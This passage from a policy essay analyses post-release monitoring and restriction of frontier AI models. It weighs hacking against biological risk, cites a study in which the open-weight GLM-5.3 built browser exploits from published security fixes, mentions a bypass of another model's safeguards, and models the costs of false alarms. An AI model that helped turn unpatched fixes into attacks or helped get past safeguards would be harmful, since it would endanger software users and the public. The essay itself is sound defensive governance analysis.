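Bova and colleagues also doubt that testing after release will lead to quick revisions of risk estimates, even though many more people can test a released model and they face no launch deadline. Companies compete to look safe, which can draw effort towards tests of risks that fall as models improve, and evaluators soon have to prepare for the next model. Bova and colleagues expect quick revisions mainly after a new system has caused a surprising and concrete hazard. No such hazard preceded the Fable 5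 order, but the order concerned a safeguard, not the estimate of what the model could do.

### The clock nobody can read

The time to the first serious harm is the hardest of the three to estimate. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government testers now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, but this doesn't establish how often such attacks would occur. By the rule of three, 36 months without a catastrophe would rule out only a constant rate above about 8% a month, and models have changed so much in that time that even this bound is a poor guide to the next year.

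The release of GLM-5.3 gave some evidence on hacking. In October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that there was little public sign that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. A wave of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", then followed. By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

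His first argument fairly challenged predictions of immediate disaster, but one month is a short test. Attackers need time to build operations, and victims may not notice or announce a break-in. The October wave is also inconclusive, because many of the people who found those flaws were presumably defenders, so it may show faster repair, faster attack or both.

### Repeated harms and irreversible ones

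Monitoring after release suits harms like fraud well, because each victim loses money separately. Restricting a model after four months still protects the people criminals would have used it to target later. Early cases also help investigators recognise later ones.

If one attack could kill a million people, evidence from that attack would come too late to save them, and restricting the model afterwards could only help prevent another. Monitoring for irreversible harms like this has to rely on earlier warnings, such as new test results, near misses and failed attempts.

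Most hacking is closer to the repeated kind. Defenders can repair software, restore backups and change passwords, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. The months before an open-weight model catches up therefore give defenders valuable time to prepare. The partners in Project Glasswing used that time to search their own code.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks only required a user to visit a malicious website. As Lambert points out, an attacker still has to get people to visit it, so the exploit is one step of several. But software makers now have less time to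 deliver a fix after publishing it.

Defenders have fewer options against biological misuse, because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen. But an attacker also needs materials and laboratory work, which may take months. That delay could give an authority time to restrict the model before the attacker has asked all the necessary questions, though the attacker would keep any answers the model had already given. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the risky tasks in either field.

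An authority should therefore act on weaker evidence in biology than in hacking, even though biological findings take longer to confirm. In hacking, it can respond partly by warning the people who maintain the affected software. Controlling access to the model matters more in biology, as do measures outside AI, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### Using the public as test subjects

The main moral objection to monitoring after release is that it turns the public into test subjects. People who join a drug trial are told the risks, agree to take part and can leave. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, its patients have not agreed to that risk and may never have used the model.

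Supporters reply that no smaller trial can find what mass use finds. They are partly right. In a model used a billion times a day, a behaviour that appears once in a billion runs would occur about once a day, but even a stage with 3 million fully monitored runs would almost certainly miss it. If developers had to find every such behaviour before release, they could never release anything.

The reply is weaker than it looks because mass use produces rare events but doesn't ensure that anyone reports them. Many of the important discoveries also came from researchers rather than mass use, including the Naptime scaffolding, the cryptographic attacks and the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. A small group with skill, time and money could have made most of them during a longer restricted stage.

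Whether the public should bear the remaining risk depends on how much harm one occurrence could do. If the model gives an insulting answer once a day, releasing it and correcting it later is reasonable. If a behaviour that appears once a day could start an epidemic, learning about it from public use is unacceptable, and the developer needs safeguards that would work even if the model had the capability. The harm to people who would have benefited from a withheld model doesn't justify exposing others to a catastrophe.

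The objection is therefore strongest when a developer skips affordable tests or monitors badly. A developer that releases a model partly to learn about it owes the public an effective search for problems, and should publish what it learns.

### Shortening the lag

In the sample licence, finding the capability took 100 of the 105 days. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month, halving that time would lower the chance that a catastrophe comes first by about 1.6 percentage points, while halving all the later steps together would lower it by less than 0.1. Better searching should therefore usually take priority. The exception is when somebody has made a discovery but not passed it on, as with the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

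An authority can decide faster if thresholds for action are already agreed. Bova and colleagues warn of motivated reasoning, in which people under deadline pressure dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then look for reasons to justify doing so. They suggest that testers register new tests in advance, stating which results they would expect if the current risk estimate is right and which if it is too low. An authority could also state beforehand what it will do in each case, so that a bad result leads directly to a response.

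Temporary restrictions allow action before a danger is fully proven. They matter most just before a developer publishes a model's weights, which is the last chance to wait. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The delay was responsible but probably too short. CAISI had needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the weights were due.

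Testers can assess a model before its release if they get early access. On 23 July, NIST (2026) published CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The developer planned to release the weights at the end of the month, so there was about a week in which the result could have affected the release. A licence could require developers to delay release until an assessment is complete, though American officials could not impose that requirement on a Chinese company.

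Rehearsing a shutdown makes a later order quicker to enforce. A developer could practise limiting one feature, moving users to a weaker model and cutting off copies on other companies' servers, and record how long each step takes. A rehearsal before the Fable 5 order could have revealed that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Hospitals and other customers that depend on a model could use the same exercise to test their backups.

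Developers could also apply each confirmed discovery to their next models. Because a successor comes out every two or three months, this may be more useful than restricting the old version. If a scaffold exposed a capability in one model, developers would be required to test the next model with it before release, and other companies would be required to test similar models. Testers would then need almost no time to find that capability in the new model. An authority would have to share such methods carefully, because they could also work on open-weight models.

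### The cost of false alarms

If an authority suspends models on weak evidence, many suspensions will be mistaken. Suppose it receives one serious report a month about a popular model, and only one report in 20 is correct. If it suspends the model for the five days it takes to check each report, the model is offline about a sixth of the time, and 19 of every 20 suspensions achieve nothing. If checking takes 22 days, the model is offline almost three-quarters of the time. Faster confirmation therefore shortens the lag and also makes early action less disruptive.

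The evidence needed to justify restricting a model also depends on how much the restriction costs. Let p be the probability that the report is correct, h the expected harm per day if it is, and c the daily cost of the restriction. Restricting the model while testers check the report is worthwhile if p × h is greater than c. Suppose a correct report would mean a 1% chance each month of a catastrophe that costs $1.2 trillion, or about $400 million a day in expected harm. The authority should then act when p is above 5% if suspending the whole model costs $20 million a day, or above 0.25% if limiting one feature costs $1 million a day.

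These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate h well, but the comparison between the two restrictions doesn't depend on h. If both block the same danger, the one that costs a twentieth as much is justified at a twentieth of the probability. Developers that can limit single features precisely would therefore protect both the public and their own revenue.

The formula leaves out some harms of suspending a model. Defenders lose access to the model, and some users may move to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards and stay there. Repeated false alarms can also make the next warning less convincing. An authority could limit this damage by publishing how many of its restrictions turned out to be mistaken and how quickly it lifted them.
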